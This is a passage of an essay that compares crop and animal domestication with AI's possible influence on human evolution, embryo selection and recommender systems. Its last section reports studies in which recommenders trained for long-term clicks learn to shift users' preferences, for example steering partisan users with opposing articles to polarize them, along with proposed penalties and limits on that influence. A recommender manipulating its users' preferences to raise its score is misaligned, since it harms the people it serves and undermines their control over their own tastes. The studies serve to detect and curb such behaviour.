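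Peleg, Abbo and Gopher (2022), in *When half is more than the whole*, dispute what the scars can prove. Emmer, another early wheat, has two versions of the main shattering gene. When a mutation disables only one, the upper half of the ear shatters and the lower half holds, so a single plant leaves both kinds of scar. The proportions at a site then depend partly on the weather and the harvest date. The researchers found such plants growing wild in Israel. The plants can persist in the wild because they still scatter some grain, so foragers could have noticed them there and deliberately taken their seed.

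This is a serious problem for the counts in wheat, but less so for barley, where a mutation in either of two genes keeps the ear whole. Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, examined both cereals at el-Hemmeh in southern Jordan. The ears were wild-type between about 9400 and 8700 BC and mostly non-shattering between 7500 and 7000 BC. The change could have been slow or rapid, since 1,200 years separate the two periods. Torn scars on the older barley suggest that people cut it before it ripened, which would have weakened selection and could help explain a slow start.

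The same excavation weakens another argument for early selection, in which archaeologists often took large grains as evidence that plants were adapting to tilled soil. Barley grains at el-Hemmeh were almost as large before the ears changed as afterwards, and the weeds found with the older grain were typical of untilled ground. Carbon isotopes, which reflect how much water a plant had, showed that larger grains tended to come from better-watered plants, although water accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in size. At least some of the early increase in grain size was therefore a response within the plant's own lifetime, and the same may be true of einkorn. Whitlam and colleagues propose that this response came first and drew people into managing the plants more closely, which then led to selection.

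Even if domestication was rapid and deliberate, the crop's dependence on people could have been unintended. Foragers who chose ears that held together would have done so to make the harvest easier, but the resulting plants could not sow themselves.

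## Horses and cats: who controls breeding and who can leave

People penned horses, chose which ones mated and changed the age at which they bred. Cats mostly moved into human settlements on their own, and nearly all of them still choose their own mates. Despite people's greater control over horses, free-living herds sustain themselves without people, which hardly any cat populations do.

### Selection for riding

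*The rise of rideable horses* (Frantz, 2025) dates the domestication of horses to about 4,500 years ago, more than 5,000 years after pigs, goats, cattle and sheep. Geneticists have sequenced DNA from hundreds of ancient horses, more than from any other species except humans, so they can trace how single gene variants became common or rare.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Selection at the GSDMC locus in horses*, tracked 266 genetic markers associated with traits such as coat colour, size and behaviour. If a variant spreads faster than expected by chance, the horses that carried it probably left more offspring. ZFPM1, a gene that affects behaviour in mice, shows an early signal of this kind from about 5,000 years ago. Intense selection at another gene, GSDMC, began about 4,750 years ago, and the favoured variants were common by about 4,150 years ago. Horses with different versions of GSDMC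 differ in body shape. When the researchers inactivated the gene in mice, the animals had straighter spines and stronger forelimbs.

Horses with the favoured variant had an estimated 20 percent more offspring than horses without it, according to Science News' *Horses may have become rideable with the help of a genetic mutation*. That corresponds to a selection coefficient of about 0.17, over fifty times the 0.003 estimated from archaeological remains for some cereals. If each copy of the variant leaves 20 percent more copies in the next generation than the alternative does, the ratio of the variant's frequency to the alternative's grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation. The variant then takes about 50 generations to rise from 1 to 99 percent. ZME Science's *A single mutation made horses rideable and changed human history* gives a selection strength of only 2 to 6 percent for the human variant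 that lets adults digest milk. At 28 years a generation, the same rise in humans would take between about 4,400 and 13,000 years.

Horse breeders also shortened the generations. Librado, Tressières and colleagues (2024), in *Widespread horse-based mobility arose around 2200 bce in Eurasia*, analysed 475 ancient horse genomes. They estimated the number of generations from accumulated mutations and from how finely ancestral chromosomes had been reshuffled. The average interval between generations was about 7.4 years over the past 15,000 years, but it fell to about 3.5 around 2200 BC. Some horses of this period had closely related parents. Wild horses avoid such matings, but they are common when breeders want a particular trait. The breeding stock had earlier shrunk to the equivalent of about 500 animals. It then grew almost fourteenfold within 30 generations, and its descendants replaced nearly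 every local lineage in Eurasia.

In *Horse genetics, archaeology, and the beginning of riding*, Anthony, Trautmann and Heyd (2026) object that people managed, milked and rode horses long before 2200 BC. They cite evidence from the Yamnaya, who herded animals on the steppe between about 3200 and 2600 BC. Two Yamnaya people had traces of horse milk in their hardened dental plaque, and some Yamnaya skeletons have changes typical of riders. At Botai in Kazakhstan, some horse teeth from about 3500 BC have wear that a rope bit could have caused, though other archaeologists think people hunted those horses. Anthony and colleagues also note that the genetic method tends to date the start of selection too late.

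This dispute is about when domestication began, and it doesn't challenge the finding that the GSDMC variant spread rapidly. If people were already riding, the selection may have arisen because horses that carried a rider well became more valuable, so their owners bred more of them. Ludovic Orlando, who worked on the genetic study, cautions that it may have missed other genes, and that new ways of handling horses would have left no trace in their DNA.

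### When the keepers' purposes changed

Later owners wanted different traits in their horses. CNRS's *Animal domestication* reports that selection favoured larger animals from the Iron Age through the Middle Ages. According to the Jerusalem Post, selection on three variants for size began 2,700, 2,600 and 1,300 years ago. PBS's *Domestic horses have existed for millennia* reports that strong, sturdy builds became popular around 1,000 years ago. Variants that help horses sprint date from the last thousand years, and Orlando told National Geographic that earlier horses were built more for endurance.

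Preferences for coat colour could reverse. *Spotted phenotypes in horses lost attractiveness in the Middle Ages* compared 201 ancient horses and found six colour types among early domestic horses and nine by the Bronze Age. Spotted coats later became rarer again. Librado and colleagues found that the pressure to breed horses young also eased after about 1000 BC, when horses had become plentiful, and returned in the last few centuries as breeders built up specialized breeds from small stocks.

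Selection could also differ from place to place. *Adaptive variation in butyrylcholinesterase-influenced lipid metabolism during horse domestication* examined a variant that affects how horses process fat. Selection made the variant more common in Asia, while changes in its frequency elsewhere are consistent with chance.

Selection thus followed what the keepers needed at the time, although geneticists have to infer those needs partly from the genes themselves. When the needs changed, later selection did not always reverse the effects of earlier selection. Breeders can make a rare colour common again but, as in maize, they cannot select a variant that the population has lost.

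The horses had no influence over what people would want from them next. Users of a recommender system are in a similar position when its operator can change the measure of success without asking them, for example from time spent watching to purchases. They may have good reason to accept the first measure and still need a say over the second, which they can demand, unlike the horses.

### Cats at the grain store

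Wildcats were unlikely candidates for domestication. They eat almost nothing but meat, live alone, defend territories and do not perform tasks on command (Driscoll, Macdonald and O'Brien, 2009, *From Wild Animals to Domestic Pets, an Evolutionary View of Domestication*). Terriers and ferrets would have been better at killing mice for farmers.

Driscoll and colleagues therefore think that cats came to people. Stored grain and rubbish attracted mice, the mice attracted wildcats, and people needed only to tolerate the cats. A cat that could bear to live near people had food all year and few predators, so natural selection would have favoured calmer cats, much as the rubbish heap favoured bolder animals in the village example.

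The genetic evidence fits weak human control over cat breeding. Domestic cats are as genetically diverse as their wild relatives and descend from at least five female lines, so there is no sign that people founded the population from a few chosen animals. At least 97 percent of domestic cats are pets of no particular breed or free-living animals, and the great majority choose their own mates. Breeders began creating fancy breeds only within the last 200 years. Most domestic cats are built like wildcats but have longer intestines, more varied coats and more breeding seasons in a year. They can also live in groups and tolerate people far better.

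Ancient DNA has since revised the place and the dates. De Martino, De Cupere and colleagues, in *The dispersal of domestic cats from North Africa to Europe*, sampled cats from the past 11,000 years. Researchers had thought some cats that lived in south-east Europe and Anatolia between 9,500 and 6,300 years ago were early companions of farmers, but these were European wildcats with some African wildcat ancestry. Domestic cats reached Europe only about 2,000 years ago, from a North African population that nobody has yet located.

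This weakens the case that domestication began in the first farming villages of the Near East, but a similar process could have happened elsewhere. In SNSB's *Later than expected*, the archaeozoologist Joris Peters suggests that rats, mice and fish waste drew North African wildcats into grain-growing settlements and ports. *The domestic cat only arrived in Europe 2,000 years ago* (Van Parys, 2025) adds that cats probably crossed the Mediterranean on grain ships, kept to hunt mice and perhaps also for their religious meaning. Egyptians venerated cats and sacrificed them on a large scale, so people may have influenced which cats spread.

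Domestic cats also continue to interbreed with wildcats. *Genomic approaches to identify hybrids and estimate admixture times* identified 138 regions of the genome where wildcat variants were especially frequent in cats of mixed domestic and European wildcat ancestry. Some genes in these regions affect communication and elusive behaviour. This may be because selection in the wild keeps favouring elusive cats even as interbreeding brings in domestic variants.

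### Breeding, leaving and surviving

Choosing their own mates has not kept cats independent. Lord and colleagues estimate that about 98 percent of cats belong to populations that need human surroundings. They cite a study that ran camera traps for 4,000 nights in a Mediterranean forest with scattered farms and recorded cats only at farms that were still in use.

Most free-living cats find their food without human help, as Driscoll and colleagues note, but they can still depend on a working farm for prey, scraps and shelter from predators. House mice seem to have depended on settlements in the same way. When people in the Near East first settled down, house mice displaced a wild species, the Macedonian mouse, around people's homes, but the Macedonian mouse returned when people became more mobile again.

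These cases raise three separate questions: who controls breeding, whether an individual can leave, and whether a population could survive after leaving. The table applies them to several animals, using evidence mainly from Lord and colleagues and from Driscoll and colleagues.

| Population | Who chooses mates? | Can individuals leave? | Can a population live without people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabled horses | Mostly people | No | Yes, as free-living herds do |
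| Free-living cats in Europe and Asia | The cats | Yes | No known case |
| Cats in remote Australia | The cats | Yes | Yes |
| Free-living dogs | The dogs | Yes | Mostly no |
| Dingoes | The dingoes | Yes | Yes |
| Working Asian elephants | Mostly the elephants | No | Yes, in the wild |
| Chickens bred for meat | People | No | No |

Most dogs are free in the first two respects but dependent in the third. They live outside direct human control, yet generally live on what human settlements provide. Selection can also occur in these surroundings without a breeder. In *Comparison of village dog and wolf genomes*, Pendleton, Shen and colleagues (2018) compared 43 village dogs with 10 wolves and found 246 genomic regions that may have been under selection during domestication, rather than during the later formation of breeds.

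Captivity does not always destroy the ability to live elsewhere. Red foxes that escape from fur farms can thrive in the wild. But captive animals can lose their fear of people, and when conservationists release carnivores, captive-born ones are more likely than wild-born ones to die through encounters with people. Chickens bred for meat have lost more, since they reproduce poorly unless keepers carefully manage their feed.

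A right to leave protects people very little if they have nowhere to go. A farm cat is free to leave the farmyard, but it faces predators and rivals outside. Likewise, a person may be free to close an account with a company, but leaving is hard if the company also handles their job applications, payments and contact with friends. Unlike cats, people can agree to keep an alternative running before they need it.

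### What comes back in feral animals

Lord and colleagues reserve the word "feral" for domestic populations that have evolved to live without people. Australia's dingoes, the clearest case, regained the ability to sustain a population in the wild but did not become wolves again.

Australia also has cats that live far from people, even in the Gibson Desert, though in lower numbers. Lord and colleagues attribute their survival there to the absence of natural competitors. The same cats might not survive in a European forest, so their success in Australia does not show that cats have regained a lost ability.

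A population can also look feral without ever having been domestic. Archaeology Magazine's *Genetic Study Offers New Thoughts on Cat Domestication* (2025) reports that DNA links Sardinia's free-living cats to North African wildcats, which people seem to have brought to the island about 2,200 years ago. Scientists had long thought the cats descended from local domestic cats. The Przewalski's horse of Central Asia is a disputed case. Anthony and colleagues describe it as a feral descendant of the Botai horses, but if people only hunted horses at Botai, its ancestors were never domestic.

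The tarpan, a free-living European horse, still carried ancestry from the continent's older horses in the nineteenth century, but almost none of that ancestry survives in modern domestic horses. A herd that escapes today can regain the habits of wild horses, but it cannot regain the lost ancestry. Cats have kept more of their original genetic variation because they never went through a narrow population bottleneck and wildcats still live nearby.

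### Zebras, elephants and the list of obstacles

People have domesticated only a few of the large mammals they know. The geographer Jared Diamond attributed this to six obstacles, any one of which could be enough to prevent domestication: a diet that is hard to supply, slow growth, reluctance to breed in captivity, a dangerous temper, a tendency to panic, and the lack of a social hierarchy that people can take over. Goats and sheep have none of these problems. Diamond thought temper was the main reason zebras were never domesticated.

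Lord and colleagues reject the idea that zebras resist domestication. In the largest attempt, the vast majority of the zebras died within a year without breeding. Other attempts also ended within a generation or two. Domestication takes many generations, so none of these attempts tested whether zebras can be domesticated. They did show that zebras, which thrive away from human disturbance, are harder than horses to keep in captivity. This is a real obstacle for anyone who has to start with captive animals.

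Driscoll and colleagues, drawing partly on Diamond, score common animals of the early farming period on six features, including diet, social structure and captive temperament. These features don't reliably predict which animals became domestic. The common fallow deer has the same six scores as the ancestors of goats, sheep and cattle, yet it has no domestic descendant in the table. Red deer have the same scores as the wild ass that gave rise to the donkey. Wildcats fail on both diet and social structure, but they became domestic because they readily exploited human surroundings, unlike most farm animals' ancestors.

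Asian elephants breed poorly in captivity, and their young grow too slowly to be worth the cost of raising. Keepers therefore tame elephants for work, release them to breed and later recapture them. An elephant can obey people all its working life without its species changing to suit them.

Some of these obstacles also apply to people. People grow up even more slowly than elephants, which would hinder anyone trying to breed them for a trait but does not slow efforts to shape their traits and preferences within a lifetime. Like zebras, people are hard to control by force because they get angry and refuse, but this gives them little protection against surroundings they enter willingly. In other respects people resemble the animals that were easiest to domesticate: they eat many kinds of food, live in large groups, often accept leaders and readily try new surroundings.

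The elephants are protected because they breed outside their keepers' control, in a place where they still need the abilities of wild elephants. A human equivalent would be for children to form their aims and skills partly in families, schools and friendships that do not involve the AI systems they will later use. This would give them something to compare those systems with, though it would not affect their genes.

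## Genetic change in people, past and under AI

For about 10,000 years, many people have lived in environments created by farming, with stored grain, dairy animals and crowded settlements. The genetic variants that spread in that time are the best evidence of how quickly human-made environments change the human gene pool.

### Milk and starch

Babies digest the sugar in milk with an enzyme called lactase, and most people produce much less of it after childhood. In some populations with a long history of dairying, many adults carry a gene variant that keeps them producing it. The usual explanation is that after people took up herding, those who could digest milk left more descendants. Lord and colleagues say only that this selection may be a response to the domestication of cattle and camels. They note that selection over less than 20,000 years is extremely hard to detect in a species as long-lived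 as humans.

The case of amylase, an enzyme that breaks down starch, is weaker. Some populations have extra copies of its gene, and researchers proposed that farmers' starchy diet had favoured these copies. Other research dates the selection to hundreds of thousands of years before farming. If that is right, the extra copies helped people live on cereals but did not arise because of them.

### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

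A genetic variant can become more common because its carriers had more children, or because a group that already carried it moved in. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. They analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, spanning 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people. They first predicted how common each variant should be from how closely the people were related. They then tested whether knowing when people lived improved the prediction, as it should if selection consistently favoured or disfavoured the variant.

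They found 479 places in the genome, including the lactase gene, with a more than 99 percent probability of selection, and they estimate the true number exceeds 3,800. Outside a group of immune genes, the median selection coefficient was 0.86 percent, compared with about 17 percent for the horse variant linked to riding. At a constant 0.86 percent, a variant takes about 1,070 generations, or 30,000 years, to rise from 1 to 99 percent frequency.

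Selection often changed direction long before that. One variant that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost nothing to about 9 percent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3 percent, perhaps because different diseases had become common. Akbari and colleagues attribute only about 2 percent of all changes in variant frequency to selection in a constant direction, and the rest to chance and fluctuating selection.

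The strongest signals of selection involve blood, immunity and inflammation. Selection on these traits intensified in the Bronze Age, which could reflect new diets, larger populations or life close to farm animals. The researchers found no clear excess of selected variants among those that affect behaviour or mental illness. Selection did not always favour variants suited to a farming diet. A variant that greatly increases the risk of coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten in wheat, rose from about zero to 20 percent in the past 4,000 years, and the researchers suspect that infections drove the rise.

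### What the scores for behaviour mean

Most behavioural traits depend on thousands of variants, each with an effect too small to detect alone. Geneticists therefore use polygenic scores, which add up many variants, each weighted by its association with a trait in living people. Over 10,000 years, the average score for light skin rose by 1.8 standard deviations, while average scores fell by 1.0 for body fat and 0.7 for schizophrenia. Average scores rose by 0.7 for intelligence tests, 1.1 for household income and 0.6 for years of schooling.

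Such trends can be artefacts of ancestry. Earlier studies overestimated selection on height for this reason, and in the new data a very large apparent trend in height disappeared once the researchers corrected for ancestry. The trend in schooling remained after this correction, and it also appeared when they used weights from East Asian studies, where patterns of ancestry are different. It appeared more weakly when they used comparisons within families.

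It is much less clear what selection was favouring. There were no schools for most of the period. The variants that raise the schooling, income and intelligence scores overlap heavily with those that lower traits related to diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism. The rise also largely stopped about 2,000 years ago, and in Iceland selection over the past century lowered the schooling score. Even at face value, a rise of 0.7 standard deviations over some 360 generations averages about 0.002 per generation. The trait itself would have changed less, because a score captures only part of the inherited variation.

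### The self-domestication hypothesis

The primatologist Richard Wrangham and the anthropologist Brian Hare think much earlier selection made people tamer. In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), Wrangham argues that people are unusually low in reactive aggression, an angry response to a threat, but unusually high in planned violence. Groups of men could plan to kill a violent bully, and over some 300,000 years such killings would have removed many of the most hot-tempered men from the population. Hare puts more weight on the advantages of friendliness, which let people cooperate and learn from one another in larger groups.

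Their evidence is partly anatomical. Living people have smaller brow ridges, shorter faces and smaller teeth than earlier humans, much as many domestic animals differ from their wild relatives. Bonobos, which are less aggressive than chimpanzees, also have smaller canine teeth and more juvenile-looking skulls. Since nobody domesticated bonobos, selection against aggression might produce these features without a breeder.

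The argument depends on a link between tameness and anatomy that the fox experiment did not establish. Softer, cooked food could also have made teeth and jaws smaller without any selection on temper, which fossils don't directly measure. The ancient-DNA results cannot settle the question because most of the proposed selection happened before the period they cover. Groups could plausibly have changed the population by punishing violent members, but smaller faces are weak evidence that this happened.

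Lord and colleagues object to describing how people evolved among themselves as domestication, which they see as a relationship between people and another species. They add that calling people more or less domestic often carries a judgement, since writers have equated being more domestic both with being civilized and with being degenerate. They also argue that people define the human-made niche and therefore cannot be more or less adapted to it. That last point is true only as a definition. Where milk is a staple, an adult who can digest it is better adapted than one who cannot. And if AI systems chose much of what people see and are offered, people would define less of their own surroundings.

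Purugganan (2022), in *What is domestication?*, also doubts that humans are domesticated, but for a different reason. He defines domestication as a mutualism in which one species controls another's fitness (its success in surviving and reproducing) to gain resources or services. Under this definition, species other than humans, such as insects, can be domesticators. As under the older definitions, an AI system would have to control people's reproduction to domesticate them, not just hold their attention.

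The comparison loses little without the word "domestication", because the breeder's equation applies to any population in which heritable differences affect reproduction, regardless of who made the environment. But we should not expect people to acquire a package of domestic traits just because some animals seem to have done so.

### Brooks's forecasts

In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?* (*Quarterly Review of Biology*, 2024), Rob Brooks treats AI partly as if it were another species that people live with and partly as a new kind of social companion. He concludes that its genetic effects will be small compared with its effects on culture and individual lives. His article for Live Science describes several ways AI could cause such genetic effects.

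One scenario begins with people and AI benefiting each other. If computers remember facts and who did what to whom, people may need less memory of their own. Smaller brains would then be little disadvantage and would make birth safer, so selection could favour them. Brooks says brains have already shrunk over recent millennia as people came to rely on writing and shared knowledge for some of the work. But Akbari and colleagues found no trend in the polygenic score for brain volume over 10,000 years, which does not rule out shrinkage but gives no support to a genetic cause. *Pan-Evo*, a paper on the evolution of information, suggests the change could take thousands of generations, because variants for small brains are usually rare and recessive, so they have an effect only in people with two copies. If one in 1,000 copies of a gene is such a variant, only about one person in a million has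 two. This argument is weaker for common variants with small effects, because selection could act on them at once.

A mutualism can also turn parasitic. Brooks's example is social media, which started as a useful way to keep in touch and then took time from sleep and friendship. If people who cannot resist such systems have fewer children, resistance could spread. That would be a harmful way to gain protection, since it depends on some people failing to resist and having fewer children as a result.

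Brooks's third route is artificial intimacy, his term for technologies that imitate friendship and love. These technologies might make people warier of anyone they meet through a screen, or make their descendants feel less lonely without human company.

The table shows how long a trait would take to move one standard deviation in people, as a test of Brooks's conclusion. The calculation assumes a constant heritability of 0.38, the average for the teosinte traits, and 28 years per generation.

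| Strength of selection | Example | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | Flowering date in maize | 8,800 | 246,000 |
| 0.02 | Ear diameter in maize | 130 | 3,700 |
| 0.1 | Invented case described below | 26 | 740 |
| 1.7 | Foxes bred for tameness | 1.5 | 43 |

In the invented case, people one standard deviation above average in resistance to AI companions have 10 percent more children than average, and those one standard deviation below have 10 percent fewer. Even with this strong effect, the population would move only about 0.14 standard deviations in a century. AI companions would also have to keep favouring the same trait for 740 years, although the systems change every few months. Only selection nearly as strong as that on the foxes would change people noticeably within two generations, so Brooks's conclusion is sound for any effect that AI has through ordinary differences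 in family size.

### AI and who has children

AI could have a larger genetic effect if it strongly influenced who becomes a parent. Noema's *How AI Is Rewriting Human Nature* speculates that AI may speed up the worldwide fall in births. This would cause selection only if people with some heritable traits cut back more than others. A given difference in number of children matters more when birth rates are low, because an extra 0.14 children is 10 percent of an average of 1.4 but only about 3 percent of an average of five.

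The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists partner choice among the things AI already influences. A dating service that pairs similar people can increase the differences between families, but it changes the population average only if some kinds of people have more children than others.

### One evolutionary individual

The institute's article describes a more radical idea, which the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They argue that people and AI could become a single evolutionary individual, meaning a unit that reproduces and undergoes selection as a whole. Their model is the complex cell, which began as a partnership between two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies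 energy and has lost most of its genes. In a human version, people might provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information.

According to Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, this would require human–AI partnerships to vary, reproduce and pass on their differences. Partnerships with today's large language models do not meet this condition. Developers retrain and update the models, and the models may affect which people do well, but no partnership has offspring. That could change if AI systems formed their own reproducing lineages and these became tied to human lineages, or if parents passed their AI on to their children. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) gives an example in which each child receives a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices.

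Companies update their systems centrally, which is a practical obstacle to that last route. If one update replaces what each family's assistant has learned, it erases the inherited differences that selection would act on. The partnerships would also have to last for many human generations, and families would have to be unable or unwilling to switch assistants.

Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that depending on AI does not make a person and a machine one mind. A driver may be lost without a navigation system, but the system remains an outside support. Shi counts integration as strongest only when both partners maintain and revise the same memories over time and use them across many activities. Shi finds that no existing system has reached that level.

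Rainey calls the analysis speculative, but he warns that in every known transition of this kind the parts lost autonomy, and that nothing guarantees the lineage that starts the process ends up in charge. People could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Hochberg had been more hopeful in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's 2025 article, where he said that such a change would not be "necessarily threatening", because many past transitions led to more complex and stable organization. This offers little reassurance about self-determination, because people, unlike mitochondria, have aims, and a stable whole could leave them with no say in those aims.

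### Embryo selection in 2026

Embryo selection can cause genetic change much faster than differences in family size can. Fertility clinics have long screened embryos for abnormal chromosomes and single-gene diseases. Polygenic screening estimates risks and traits that depend on many genes, and the first child selected with it was born in 2020. By 2026 at least four companies were selling it, according to Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*. WAER (2026), an American public radio station, reports that one of them, Orchid, calculates only health risks, while Herasight also predicts height, body mass index, longevity and IQ.

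Choosing the embryo with the lowest predicted risk out of five is predicted to cut the chance of type 2 diabetes from 30 to 20 percent, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. Nobody has been able to check such forecasts against the selected children's adult health, because the oldest is about six. Michigan Public (2026) reports that professional bodies consider the scores too unreliable. Use is also limited. The Washington Post's *Inside the Silicon Valley push to breed super-babies* found that Orchid's customers came mostly from its founder's wealthy social circle.

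To estimate roughly what wider use could do, suppose that parents pick the highest-scoring of five embryos and that the score captures a tenth of the variation in a trait. The best of five random draws from a bell curve averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and about half of the inherited variation occurs between siblings. The chosen child would then exceed the siblings' average by 1.16 × √(0.1 × 0.5), or about 0.26 standard deviations. If 1 percent of children were chosen this way, the population average would move by 0.0026 standard deviations per generation, a third of the rate for ear diameter in early maize. If all children were chosen this way and all parents wanted the same trait, the average would move one standard deviation in about 110 years.

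Some companies hope to combine screening with lab-grown eggs, which could raise the number of embryos. With 100 embryos to choose from, the gain per generation would be about 0.56 and the time would fall to about 50 years. Change that fast would overturn Brooks's conclusion that the genetic effects will be small, although people could still learn new habits and tastes far faster.

Much would depend on who chose the direction of genetic change. When parents want different things for their children, their choices would partly cancel out in the population average. But if most parents accepted the same default ranking from a few companies, or followed the same AI adviser, their choices would shift the average in one direction. The children would have had no say in those choices.

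## Recommender systems that gain by changing their users

Recommender systems can shape people within days because they choose much of what people see. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports that recommendations accounted for 80 percent of nearly 97 billion hours of viewing on Netflix.

### How the incentive arises

Suppose a news app shows a user one item a day. The user clicks on varied news with probability 0.6. The app could instead show angry political commentary, which the user at first clicks on with probability 0.3. After three days of commentary the user has a taste for it, and from then on clicks on it with probability 0.9. Over H days, varied news earns 0.6H clicks on average, while commentary earns

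3 × 0.3 + 0.9 × (H − 3) = 0.9H − 1.8

If the operator counts clicks over five days, varied news gets more than commentary, 3.0 to 2.7. The two are equal at six days. Commentary gets more over ten days, 7.2 to 6.0, and over thirty days, 25.2 to 18.

Some systems have no cut-off and count a click as worth a fixed fraction of a click the day before. Recommending commentary loses 0.3 clicks a day for three days and then gains 0.3 a day indefinitely, so it raises the weighted total of clicks if that fraction is above about 0.79.

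This can happen without anyone planning it. An operator who wants people to keep using the app might measure success by clicks over ten days and apply reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and repeats those that lead to higher scores. If the program first picks between the two kinds of item at random, one user in eight gets commentary on each of the first three days. These users click less at first, but if the program keeps showing them commentary, their ten-day totals tend to be higher, so it makes that sequence more likely. Eventually it starts with commentary for every user of this kind. The program learns this from items and clicks alone, so it needs no data on whether users have changed, and the engineers don't need to know that they have.

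The score is the same whether the change is good or bad. If the three days had introduced the user to chamber music, the user might be grateful. Carroll and colleagues, whose 2024 paper described Alice and Bob, point out that the influence can seem desirable when the same mathematics is paired with a different story.

Platforms train their recommender systems for long-term results. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a method that Pinterest uses on several parts of its service. The method rewards recommendations for what users do afterwards, including having deeper sessions and taking up things beyond their established interests. In tests on live users, it consistently improved engagement and retention. The system is therefore rewarded partly for a change in the user, though the user may welcome that change, as when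 someone who came for recipes discovers gardening.

### Hidden incentives and user tampering

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when learning algorithms act on incentives to cause "auto-induced distributional shift", a change that an algorithm causes in its own incoming data. A recommender can cause this shift by shaping what its users like. It can also drive away users whose clicks are hard to predict, which changes the audience even if no individual changes.

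Engineers can try to hide a system's incentive to change its users by scoring it only on immediate results. An incentive is hidden if training never leads the algorithm to act on it. Researchers tested this approach with a repeated game in which cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A program that learns only from the current round's points should never cooperate, and ordinary learners almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the learners often cooperated, although each still learned only from the current round. Another standard algorithm cooperated most of the time in three of five runs, even without copying.

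Population-based training is selection in the strict sense, but it acts on software. If the learners' scores follow a bell curve, each replacement has a selection strength of about 0.56, compared with 0.02 for ear diameter in early maize. The engineers resemble Darwin's unconscious breeders, who merely kept their best animals. When engineers train a recommender this way, they breed the program, and users are part of the environment it adapts to.

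The researchers also simulated a news service, designed so that seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic and users who disliked the top article came back less often. Population-based training made the recommenders' predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user. At equal accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused more change than ordinary ones only when accuracy was above 60 percent. To prevent learners from benefiting from their own earlier influence, the researchers rotated them among separate copies of the environment. This largely worked in the simple game but not in the news service.

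In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied systems that explicitly count future clicks. They define a system as exploiting user tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations could not change users' preferences. Their simulated system recommended 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 probability of clicking on any other. Each article from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a probability of 0.75.

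With left-wing users, the trained system spent most of the first quarter of the run identifying their leaning. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and switched to left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whose tastes it could not shift, mostly got centrist articles. The same three phases appeared with partisan users who were not part of its training.

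The system gained little by polarizing people. A simple rule that recommended articles at random for the first ten, then recommended only the source with the best record, got a similar number of clicks. An operator could have avoided the tampering and lost few clicks, but training produced it every time. The simulation cannot show how often this would happen on a real platform, where a program has far more content to try and people's reactions are less regular.

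### Measuring and penalizing the change

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to forecast how a recommender will change users' preferences before it is released. The method trains a model on records of what an existing system showed and what users chose. The model infers each user's preferences from these choices and simulates how those preferences would change under a new recommender. Designers then compare the forecast with the preferences users had at the start and with those they would have developed under random recommendations. The researchers call the changes under random recommendations "natural" and use them to approximate how preferences would develop without a recommender.

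Training can also penalize departures from these reference points. The penalized system gets credit for an item based on how much the user values it now, would have valued it at the start, and would have valued it after the natural course. The researchers tested this on simulated users who tended to adopt tastes that suited the recommendations. The table shows the average total over ten recommendations.

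| Recommender | Value by current preferences (engagement) | Value by original preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Counts long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Counts long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system had the highest engagement, but it recommended items that users would have valued at about zero under their original preferences. The penalty largely corrected this and reduced engagement by 30 percent. The paper calls that reduction slight, though few companies would consider it so.

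These figures come from systems trained directly on the simulated users. When the researchers trained on forecasts instead, the penalized system still did better. But the forecasts overestimated the unpenalized system, putting its combined value on the three measures at 7.17 when the true value was 3.36. An auditor who relied on such forecasts could pick the better of two systems and still badly underestimate the harm done by the worse one.

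The researchers set up the simulation so that the recommender would gain by changing its users, and real people's preferences may develop in more complicated ways. Random recommendations are also a poor stand-in for life without a recommender, in which people still have friends, teachers and newspapers. The penalty applies to welcome changes too, such as a lasting new interest.

Kanwal and Tran propose a related limit, which they call bounded influence. It caps how far a system may move a person's preferences from a baseline course, both in total and at each step. In the news example, suppose the app may raise the user's click rate on commentary by no more than 0.2 in total. The rate then stops at 0.5, below the 0.6 for varied news, so the app never gains from the detour. A daily maximum without a total limit would only slow the change, so a system that optimized over enough days would still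 gain from it.

Users can also limit a recommender's influence themselves. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people who sometimes ignore recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. Under some conditions, these users are better off than people who click at a fixed rate, even though they see less content. This defence requires people to notice the drift.

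### When the measure of success can change

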